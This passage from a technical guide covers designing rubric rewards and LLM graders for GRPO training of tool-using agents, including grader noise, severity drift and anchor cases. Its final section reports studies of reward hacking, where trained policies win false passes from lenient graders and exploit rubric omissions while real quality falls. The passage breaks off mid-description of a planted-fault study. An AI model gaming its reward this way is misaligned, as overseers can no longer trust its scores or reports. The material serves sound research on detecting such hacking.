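The usual argument for more items is that averaging cancels grading errors. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. If each item's score has error variance σ², and the errors on any two items have correlation ρ, the average of K equally weighted items has variance

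σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

If item errors are independent, going from three items to nine cuts the error variance of the average score from 0.33σ² to 0.11σ². If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only from 0.67σ² to 0.56σ², and adding more items can't bring it below 0.5σ². The 0.5 is illustrative, but some correlation is likely when one grader reads the same run for every item. If the grader overlooks the message in which the user approved a deletion, it will wrongly fail every item that depends on that approval.

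A longer rubric also gives each item less weight. With equal weights, failing one item lowers the score by 1/K, which is 0.33 with three items and 0.11 with nine. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the grading error falls only from 0.82σ to 0.75σ, so a single critical failure is nearly three times harder to distinguish from noise in the longer rubric. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, doesn't help, because it scales the noise and the effect of the failure equally.

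Aich and colleagues measured dilution in their expert rubrics for two sets of agent tasks, GDPval (professional work) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). Five experts simulated by GPT-5.5 voted on whether each item was essential. The researchers then calculated the largest share of the score that a response could keep after failing one essential item and passing everything else, which averaged 95%. A rubric with fifteen equally weighted items would already give 93%, so much of this probably comes from rubric length alone.

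Weighting the items can make the problem worse. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the panel tended to rate the more heavily weighted items as less essential. The panel consisted of model-generated personas, though, and the humans who wrote the rubrics may sometimes have been right.

Very short rubrics allow few distinct scores. Three equally weighted yes-or-no items allow only four, so at least some of eight rollouts must tie. Adding a distinct item can break such ties, but a paraphrase of an existing item can break them only if the grader scores the two versions differently, and that difference is noise.

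### Missing, repeated and compound items

The number of items matters less than whether each one adds something. Aich and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging their 60 expert rubrics and seeing how 17 measures of quality changed. Three of the faults alter the length:

| Fault | How they damaged half the items | Average change in length | Effect on their measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing items | Deleted them | −7.3 | The remaining items looked healthy; coverage of the task's aims fell slightly |
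| Repeated items | Added a paraphrase of each | +7.3 | The redundancy score rose, as it did for no other fault |
| Compound items | Merged them in pairs | −3.9 | Average relevance rose |

A compound item relates to more of the task than either of its parts, so it looks more relevant. If designers reward an automated rubric writer for the average relevance of its items, it can raise its score by merging them.

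Aich and colleagues didn't train a policy on the damaged rubrics, but the reward formula shows what each fault would do. Suppose the office assistant's four original items (asking first, writing a discreet email, summarizing accurately and replying briefly) had equal weights.

Without the first item, asking earns nothing, and the extra message may even lose the assistant its mark for brevity. If the rubric writer instead adds two paraphrases of the summary item, a bad summary loses half the score, and the share for asking falls from 25% to 17%. If the writer merges the first two items, an assistant that asks but leaks payroll figures scores the same as one that leaks them without asking.

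Rubric criteria often repeat each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* classified 11.3% of its rubric criteria as duplicates and 7.2% as formatting, compared with 13.5% as critical. *CDRRM* (2026), which presents a method for generating rubrics, reports that most examples in existing datasets have at least seven criteria. When its researchers randomly removed one to three criteria from a reward model's training data and retrained the model, accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.7%. They conclude that many criteria are redundant, although the model may also have learned enough from the preferences themselves without the missing criteria.

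Repeating a requirement also makes it less likely to be removed at random. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria during training so that the policy doesn't overfit to them. If a requirement appears three times and each copy has an independent 30% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 2.7% of the time. One version of the method therefore groups criteria with similar meanings and drops each group together, which restores the 30% chance.

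*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit guidance on writing items, in its instructions to GPT-4.1. Each item should test one aspect and contain everything needed to judge it. Together, the items should cover an ideal response without penalising the same error twice. The instructions set no target number, but give a rule of thumb that the model should fail about half the items.

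That rule keeps items informative. If each rollout has an independent 50% chance of passing an item, all eight rollouts get the same verdict less than 1% of the time, compared with 66% of the time at a 95% pass rate. But the rule suits quality items better than safety items, since a well-trained assistant should almost always pass an item like "asks before deleting".

*Chasing the Tail* also shows how much the choice of distinctions matters. Its researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring responses to a prompt and had it refine the rubric to distinguish between them. Some refinements broke complex items into parts, and others removed repetition. In medicine, a policy trained on the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model, and one trained on the refined rubrics won 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but the score on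 HealthBench also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that grouping medical criteria reduced the damage from training. Breaking up compound items is compatible with this finding, because the grader can judge the parts separately while the code gives credit only if all of them pass. This keeps each verdict simple and lets the designer decide where to allow partial credit.

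### Weighing items by what they reveal

Another way to get more from a short rubric is to use the pattern of passes and failures instead of just adding up points. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. It assumes that each response has an underlying quality *z*, and that the chance of passing item *j* rises with it:

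P(pass item j) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The difficulty *b_j* is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination *a_j* determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality near that point. If *a_j* is low, good and bad responses pass almost equally often, so the verdict is weak evidence of quality.

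A small network predicts both values from the prompt and the item's text, and updates its predictions from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of *z*, the response's quality, given all its verdicts and a normal prior centered on zero. For example, two items might have discrimination 1 and difficulties 0 and 2. A plain count would give the same score to a response that passes only the harder item and one that passes only the easier item, but with a prior variance of 1, the first gets a reward of about 0.6 and the second about 0.4.

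Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics for text responses, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. When training used item response theory instead of the usual weighted sum, the model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria. For two other starting models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. The method looks promising for Qwen3.5-4B but hasn't shown a general advantage, and each condition had only one training run.

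Its more useful result may be about cost. In this study, 52% to 80% of criteria received the same verdict for every rollout in a group. Under a weighted sum, those verdicts contribute nothing to the update. The estimates of difficulty and discrimination allow the training code to choose, after each verdict, which remaining item should reveal most about the current rollouts. The table shows the weighted rubric score for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over the four datasets, with the prediction network frozen:

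| Reward | Share of items judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | All | 73.8 |
| Weighted sum | Random half | 71.4 |
| Item response theory | All | 75.2 |
| Item response theory | 80%, chosen by the method | 74.9 |
| Item response theory | 50%, chosen by the method | 73.9 |
| Item response theory | Random half | 73.2 |

Skipping a fifth of the items made results only slightly worse, but skipping half lost nearly all of the gain from item response theory. Even then, results matched those of a weighted sum with every item graded, and a whole training step took 24% to 29% less time on the two datasets where the researchers measured it.

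Two of the method's assumptions matter for tool calls. The first is that verdicts are independent once quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues found leftover dependence mainly between items with similar wording, so paraphrases can still count twice, and a designer should remove them first. The second is that every item measures the same underlying quality, but an assistant can do excellent work and still delete files without asking. If careful and careless runs do equally well on the other items, an item that checks whether the assistant asked for confirmation will get little weight. Discrimination measures how well an item predicts general quality, not how much harm a failure causes, so safety items need a separate term or a veto.

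### What grading costs

Yazdani and colleagues graded only finished responses, and grading was still the longest stage of every training step they timed. Grading every tool call against a rubric takes far longer.

If the office assistant makes ten tool calls per rollout and each call is graded on five items, eight rollouts of one task require 8 × 10 × 5 = 400 verdicts. That takes 80 grader calls if the grader returns all five verdicts on a tool call together. Applying five items once to each finished rollout would require only 40 verdicts, or eight grader calls. Yazdani and colleagues used 32 tasks per training step, and at that number the per-action rubric requires 12,800 verdicts, or 2,560 grader calls, for each update.

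The grader also has to read everything in the rollout up to the tool call it is judging. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, grading ten calls means reading 1,000 tokens for the first, 2,000 for the second and so on, or 55,000 per rollout. Twenty calls require 210,000, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the reading. For eight rollouts of ten calls each, the grader reads 440,000 tokens if it handles the five items together and 2.2 million if it handles them separately. Caching the shared history can avoid much of the repeated processing.

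Code checks reduce the number of verdicts the grader gives, but not always the number of grader calls. If code handles three of the five items, the grader gives only 160 verdicts but still needs 80 calls, because every action has two items left to grade. Checking some actions entirely with code reduces the number of calls too. If only three of the ten tool calls change anything, such as by deleting a file or sending an email, grading only those takes 24 calls.

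A smaller grader may also be enough. In *ARCO*, a rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters led to the same 42.8% accuracy as one with 4 billion. The smaller model kept learning during training and judged a narrow task, so a small off-the-shelf grader may not do as well on an office assistant's emails.

### Choosing and pruning items

Since *ARCO*'s results were nearly flat from one criterion to nine, cost is a good reason to begin with about three to five items per tool call. The following procedure is one way to choose them:

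1. Collect trial runs and list everything that went wrong, along with any serious failures that could happen but didn't. Write one item for each. This list can be long.
2. Split any item whose parts could fail separately. If credit should depend on all the parts, put that rule in the scoring code.
3. Mark the items that code can check, and limit the others to the kinds of tool call they concern. An item about confidential text belongs on emails, not on folder listings.
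4. Look for repetition by asking whether removing an item would change what the rubric tests. A prerequisite is not a duplicate. "Opens the file before deleting it" and "asks before deleting it" may often pass together, but an assistant can do either without the other.
5. Check that a good run loses much of its score when one critical verdict changes to a failure. If it doesn't, give that item more weight or make it a veto.
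6. Grade several rollouts of many tasks. Remove quality items that almost never separate the rollouts, starting with those that need a grader. Keep safety items even if every run passes them, and use code for them where possible to keep them cheap.
7. Train one policy on the short rubric and another on the long list, then score both on the long list and have people read a sample of the runs. If the policy trained on the short rubric does worse on an item that was left out, put that item back.

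A person still needs to do step 4. When Aich and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which fault, if any, a rubric had, it answered correctly 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier using their quality measures identified the fault in 75% of damaged rubrics, but it compared each one with its undamaged original, which a designer writing a new rubric won't have.

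## How can the grader's scores be kept steady?

The same tool call can pass a well-written item on one reading and fail it on the next, because a language model usually samples its answer. Scores also depend on the grading model, its version, and the rest of the prompt. Human examiners are similarly inconsistent, and exam boards address this partly with score anchors, which are level descriptions or scored examples that define what a given score means.

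Most evidence on how steady graders' scores are comes from essays, summaries and chat responses, not tool calls. GRPO's arithmetic is the same for tool calls, but the grading errors may differ in size.

### What goes wrong without anchors

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most common score for a response 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%.

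The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the strongest graders gave even the worse response in each pair an average of 7 to 8 on a scale of 1 to 10. This made ties common. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses in a pair the same score about 42% of the time on a five-point scale and 27% of the time on a ten-point scale.

Graders also differ in severity, or how low they tend to score work of a given quality. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so choosing a grader by correlation wouldn't reveal this difference. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient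 models' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

A new version of a model can also shift scores. All five version changes in the audit shifted the average score, by between 19 and 133 points, or up to 13% of the scale. The direction was unpredictable: scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable halfway through the study.

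### What GRPO does with an unsteady score

Adding the same amount to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so a grader that marks every rollout 0.13 too low does no harm. *RecurSE* (2026), which trains graders with GRPO, gives this as the reason the numeric range of its scores doesn't matter.

Random noise doesn't cancel. The table shows four equally good rollouts under different graders:

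| Grader | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Steady but harsher | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Noisy | 0.85, 0.75, 0.85, 0.75 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Noisy, after a second reading of the second rollout | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.75 | +0.6, +0.6, +0.6, −1.7 |
| Two versions, each scoring half the group | 0.80, 0.80, 0.67, 0.67 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

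The noisy grader's scores differ by only 0.10, but the policy gets the same advantages as it would from scores of 0.90 and 0.10. A stricter or more lenient grader is harmless only while the same version of it scores the whole group. If a provider switches versions partway through a group, the change in strictness will look like a difference in quality.

The second reading changes one rollout's score and all four advantages. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this spillover when they had the same grader score fixed groups of responses twice. Some pairs of gradings led to updates that pointed partly in opposite directions. Their method uses double-graded groups to estimate how far the advantages could be off, then shrinks or skips updates that might reverse direction. Across ten text benchmarks, it had the best average of the training methods they compared, for both model families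 they tried.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the problem as a formula. If *Δ_j* is the true gap between rollout *j* and the group's average, and *ξ_j* is the grader's error on that rollout, GRPO works with

Δ_j + (ξ_j − mean(ξ))

If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the group is large, a rollout whose true quality is one standard deviation above average gets a positive advantage 98% of the time when the noise is half as large as the real spread in quality, 84% when they are equal, and 69% when the noise is twice as large. The same grader therefore becomes less useful as a policy improves and its rollouts become more alike. Zhang and colleagues blame this kind of noise for the collapse of their step-level training.

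When rubric scores are bunched together, the policy learns almost entirely from any other part of the reward, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows. If the rubric is the whole reward, the small differences between scores may be mostly noise, and GRPO magnifies them, as it does in any near-tie.

One remedy is to stop dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The noisy grader's advantages would then be ±0.05, while scores of 0.90 and 0.10 would still give ±0.40. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a learned reward model supplied the scores. It made little difference in mathematics, where a program checked the answers exactly.

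### Where a shift in severity still matters

A constant shift does matter when the training code compares a score with a fixed number. Sunkavalli tested a pass mark of 600 with one of the harshest models, Amazon's Nova Lite. Of all the essays, 56% were passed by humans but failed by the model. Correcting the model's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that humans had failed.

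A veto item with a cutoff is one such pass mark. If the office assistant's request for confirmation must score at least 2 out of 3 to avoid a veto, a harsher grader could veto every run in the group, leaving the agent nothing to learn from, and a more lenient one could let vague requests through.

Fixed penalties have the same weakness. *RUBAS* gives −0.5 to a run that hits the token limit. A finished run that scores −0.45 ranks just above it, but if a new grader is harsher by 0.1, the finished run scores −0.55 and ranks below it. On a chart of average reward, a new grader version can also look like a sudden change in the agent.

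Combining rewards before normalisation can also cause trouble, depending on how the code does it. If it adds the rubric score to another reward, a constant shift in the grader's scores still cancels, but the rubric loses influence relative to the other reward if the grader starts using a narrower part of the scale. Multiplying the rewards is more fragile because even a constant shift doesn't cancel. Suppose two of four solutions are correct and have rubric scores of 0.8 and 0.6, while the two wrong ones get zero. The weaker correct solution has an advantage of +0.7. If the grader scores both correct solutions 0.3 lower, that advantage falls to +0.5, although the solution hasn't changed.

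In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining correctness with a rubric score when training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model scored 46.7% on a set of olympiad problems when correctness was multiplied by a rubric score of 0, 0.5 or 1, hardly better than the 46.3% it scored with correctness alone. It scored 51.3% with their method, which normalises correctness over the whole group and the rubric score over the correct solutions only, then adds the two.

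Separate normalisation also removes constant shifts in the rubric score, but it doesn't remove noise, so it needs a fairly reliable grader. If eight solutions are all correct and equally good, and the grader mistakenly gives one 0.5 and the rest 1, the solution scored 0.5 gets an advantage of −2.6.

### Yes-or-no items or a scale?

A yes-or-no item gives the grader fewer ways to score the same work differently. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research agents with 2,593 criteria, compared yes-or-no grading with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. Agreement between people and model graders, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that gap arises because guessing correctly is harder with three options than with two, but the results also show that "partial" is a difficult category to apply when it isn't defined.

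Other studies favour scales with about five levels for qualities that come in degrees:

- *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that five levels gave modestly more reliable scores than three for qualities such as coherence, and that seven brought no consistent further gain.
- *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, found that three graders agreed most often on a five-point scale for its two safety categories. It kept three points for an outcome that was simply failure, partial success or success.
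- *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales on six benchmarks and found the closest agreement with people on a scale of 0 to 5.

These results are consistent with each other if a scale should have as many levels as there are outcomes the grader can tell apart. For example, a confirmation request either came before a deletion or didn't, but its usefulness to the user can vary by degree.

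The wording around the scale also matters. The item response study found that more detailed instructions made scores more consistent when the prompt changed. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the same five level descriptions but listed them from 5 down to 1. On one benchmark, this changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of a small Qwen model's. The reversed order wasn't clearly worse, and GPT-4o's correlation with human scores rose slightly. But if a developer edits the prompt halfway through training, the scores before and after the edit in effect come from different graders.

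For the office assistant, code can check that a request for confirmation came before the first deletion. The grader's item could then be whether the request gave the user enough information to decide:

| Score | What the request contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Omits at least one file that the assistant later deletes | "Shall I tidy up the folder?" |
| 1 | Names every file | "Delete `draft_v2` and `old_contract`?" |
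| 2 | Also states that deletion is permanent | "Permanently delete `draft_v2` and `old_contract`?" |
| 3 | Also reports correctly whether the contents exist elsewhere | "Permanently delete `draft_v2` and `old_contract`? `draft_v3` includes everything in `draft_v2`, but I found no other copy of the contract." |

None of the levels uses words such as "clear" or "adequate", which graders would interpret differently. The scale can also be split into three yes-or-no questions. Code can answer the first by comparing the file names in the request with those in the later deletion calls. The grader can answer the other two separately, and the code can count the passes up to the first failure. This gives a graded score without asking the grader to choose a number.

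A yes-or-no verdict can still flip when a case is close to the line. If the grader's token probabilities are available, the code can use them instead of a sampled answer. Girrbach and colleagues multiply each possible score by the model's probability of giving it, and add the results:

S = Σ_n n · p(n)

A grader's score can be the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gives each one. If it gives a response an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, the response scores 7.6. This makes ties rare and removes the randomness of sampling. Scoring this way raised average accuracy on pairs of responses by up to five percentage points. However, the method needs a grader that states its score without writing out its reasoning first, and it failed with some models because their probabilities were too poorly calibrated.

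### Does a scored example in the prompt help?

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested scored examples on RewardBench 2, where the grader has to give the best of four responses the highest score. That is close to what GRPO needs, because only the comparison within the group counts. For each question, they added a response to a different question to the prompt, together with its score. The table shows the percentage of questions on which GPT-5.4 picked the right response:

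| Addition to the prompt | One call per response | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| A good response and its score | 72.4 | within 0.2 of 81.5 |
| A bad response and its score | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| One of each | about 73 | within 0.2 of 81.5 |
| A good response from another category | 72.4 | within 0.2 of 81.5 |
| One sentence on what matters in this category | 74.7 | 83.6 |

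Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so only the bad example gives a noticeable improvement, and that improvement disappears when the code averages eight calls. The sentence on what matters adds almost no overhead and helps in both columns. In mathematics, for example, the instruction was to focus on valid reasoning and a correct final answer.

The examples might have helped more if their scores had been better. GPT-5.4 had scored them itself in a single call, so they could make the grader more consistent with its own scale but not bring it closer to a human's.

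The kind of example also affects the scores. Li and colleagues used example answers to the same question being scored. Answers labelled 1 to 4 pulled several graders towards the same score, while an answer with full marks gave some of the highest correlations with human scores. A full-mark answer shows the grader what a correct response contains, which an answer to another question can't do. For tool calls, where several routes may be equally good, a full-mark example could also lead the grader to penalise any other route, which is also the problem with matching a reference run.

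### Repeated calls and separate calls

Averaging the scores from eight calls raised accuracy far more than any example did, and averaging three gave about 70% of the gain. One reason is that averaging reduced ties, which the test counts as errors, from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions. Even with the sampling temperature set to zero, the hosted model's output varied between calls, and averaging eight calls raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

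Sunkavalli is less favourable to repeated grading, and finds that it makes scores more stable but not more accurate. Nine of the 12 models were consistent enough with one call, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best model's average score over three calls was further from one human rater's score than the second human rater's was.

Sunkavalli measures how far a model's score is from a human's, and averaging can't remove the part of that gap caused by the model's severity. Lail and Markham measure only which response scores highest, so severity cancels out, as it does in GRPO.

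Sunkavalli's own figures suggest how much repetition could help GRPO. They divide the variance in essay scores among several sources:

| Source of variation | Variance | In GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 13,716 | The signal |
| Severity of the model | 4,048 | Cancels |
| A model's particular opinion of an essay | 3,471 | Stays |
| Random variation between calls | 1,877 | Shrinks with repetition |

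With one call per essay, the errors that GRPO can't cancel have a variance of 5,348. Repeating the call without limit would reduce that by about a third, to 3,471. The remaining variance comes from models consistently overrating or underrating particular essays. Sunkavalli chose the essays to cover the whole range of human scores. Rollouts from one policy probably differ less, so the errors would matter more in training.

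Extra calls can also let the grader score each item separately. When a grader scores several items at once, its overall impression may influence every score, which examiners call the halo effect. For example, a polished email to the accountant could make the grader more likely to mark its summary as accurate. Sunkavalli had six inexpensive models score five writing skills, each in a separate call. The median correlation between skills, after controlling for essay quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

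If errors on five equally weighted items had those correlations, the error variance of their average would fall from 0.45σ² to 0.33σ², but grading would take five calls instead of one. A reasonable compromise is to grade the serious items separately and the minor ones together.

### Tying scores to evidence and to human judgement

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao et al., 2026) combines several of these remedies in a method called RULERS. A model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist with level descriptions and rules for evidence, and the program reuses this text unchanged for every response. The grader marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which code checks against the response where possible. Finally, a regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

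The table shows agreement with human scores for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count more than small ones:

| Dataset | One direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

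Calibration alone explains roughly a third of the improvement on the two essay datasets and just over half on the other two. The comparison somewhat favours RULERS, because its regression can learn from several scores per response, while the calibrated baseline has only one. Removing the stored checklist, the evidence or the last stage of calibration lowered agreement on every dataset, but often by less than the margin of error. With two Llama graders, RULERS wasn't the best method for summaries.

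Evidence is easier to check for tool calls than for essays, because the grader can cite a step number and an argument, and code can confirm that the call contains that argument. The code can't confirm that the evidence supports the verdict. This check also doesn't work for rubric items that require something to be absent. For example, a grader that finds nothing confidential in an email has nothing to quote.

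When calibrating, RULERS rounds its final score to the human scale, which would create ties between rollouts in training. It would be better to give GRPO the unrounded score and keep the rounded one for reports and pass marks.

### When the grader sees an earlier score

Showing a grader an earlier score can also bias its own scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The share of texts that Claude scored at 4 or above dropped by 22 percentage points.

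Seeing an earlier verdict also made mistakes harder to correct. Of a set of business messages that another model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it judged them afresh and 11.3% when it saw the earlier label. It also changed its answer on 10% of the messages it had classified correctly when the prompt presented a wrong label as the earlier verdict. An instruction to ignore the earlier verdict prevented the overall loss of accuracy on those messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in a test with numerical scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger.

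If a grader using a per-action rubric scores each tool call in one continuing conversation, a low mark for the second call could lower the mark for the third. This effect wouldn't cancel in GRPO, because each rollout has its own history of marks. The safest approach is to show the grader the agent's earlier steps but not the grader's own earlier verdicts, and to track those verdicts in code. The effect was weakest for code review, the task in the study closest to judging tool calls, but that result is based on five texts.

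### A fixed set of anchor cases

Developers can avoid version changes by running an open-weight grader and never updating it. With a hosted grader, they need a way to detect changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that also have human scores. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the grader's scores means the grader has changed. If average reward falls while the grader's scores on these cases stay the same, the agent has probably got worse.

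Li tested this on a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 cases and one rescored after every five ordinary items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on chat responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 cases and one rescored after every 20 items, it detected the switch only 7% of the time. A common alternative, repeating a standard significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the chat runs in which nothing had changed.

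Developers need fewer cases when they know a new version of the grader has arrived. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually reveal four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

Both monitors check for a change in the average score, which GRPO mostly cancels. A change in how the grader ranks the rollouts is more harmful, and it can occur even when the average barely moves. In Li's data, switching graders moved the average correctness score by less than 0.01 but changed 30% of the individual scores. An anchor set for training should therefore include whole groups of rollouts for the same task, so that developers can check whether the new grader ranks them as people did.

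For the office assistant, each case would contain the user's request, every step up to the call in question, the tool outputs, and verdicts from at least two people. The set should include:

- clear passes and clear failures for every item that needs a grader;
- a request for confirmation at each of the four levels described above, and some that fall just short of the next level;
- the same call in different circumstances, such as deleting `draft_v2` with and without having read `draft_v3`;
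- emails that differ only in whether they contain the payroll figures;
- runs in which the final reply sounds careful but the calls were not, and the reverse;
- long runs in which the user's approval came many steps before the deletion;
- groups of four to eight rollouts of one task, ranked by people, from both early and late in training.

A few of these cases could also serve as scored examples in the grader's prompt, but they must then be removed from the monitoring set, because a case can't fairly test for drift once its correct score is in the prompt.

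## How do agents learn to satisfy the rubric without behaving well?

A grader can be consistent and still reward the wrong behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score but not the quality it is meant to measure.

An agent can satisfy a rubric without behaving well if the rubric omits something that matters or if the grader passes an item the agent hasn't met. For example, if no item requires an office assistant to read a file before deleting it, the assistant can delete unread contracts and still earn full marks. The grader might also accept "I'm about to tidy the folder" as a request for permission. A better grader would reject that message, but it would still give full marks to the assistant that deleted unread contracts.

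### When the grader passes items that aren't met

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded some of the training runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded the others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On the starting model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of both.

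Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the items that the training grader now passed but had failed at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these new passes, by weight, all three panel models rejected:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

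With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so a more capable policy didn't prevent it.

The share of false passes can rise even if the policy gets no better at misleading the grader. As real improvement slows, the grader's ordinary errors account for more of the new passes. But an outside test, HealthBench, suggests a worse problem than ordinary grader error. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

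The false passes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the item had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false passes as GPT-OSS-120B, but they were split among the three groups in almost the same proportions. With the office assistant, the grader could pass a confirmation request that names the files but doesn't say that deletion is permanent. It could also take a remark about "reviewing the folder" as proof that the assistant read each file, or accept approval for one file as approval for another.

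Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample responses *y*, and compare how probable the policy finds them with and without the rubric *C*:

Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)], per token

Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same thing without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training score did not indicate when to stop training. But Δ is measured against the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

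### When the rubric leaves something out

The medical run with the strong grader shows how much that matters. When the panel's models compared the trained policy with the starting model using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the two without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. These are the changes in their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

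| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

For these comparisons, the judges had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which somewhat favoured the starting model. But the number of incorrect claims rose during training, so the decline didn't only reflect a preference for shorter answers.

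About 90% of the rubric weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while its result on the rest fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, but the mechanism is plausible. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer includes much more easily than all the ways an answer can be wrong or padded.

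Compared with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger grader reduced the loss in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science, but quality still fell in both.

Checklists for agents probably have the same imbalance. Zhang and colleagues' checklists mostly give credit for things the agent has done, and the instructions for writing them don't allow a limit on the number of tool calls. An agent could therefore add calls that might satisfy an item, with almost no risk to its score.

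### Which tricks a policy finds first

In ordinary training, several faults in the grader act at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known fault. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with this reward:

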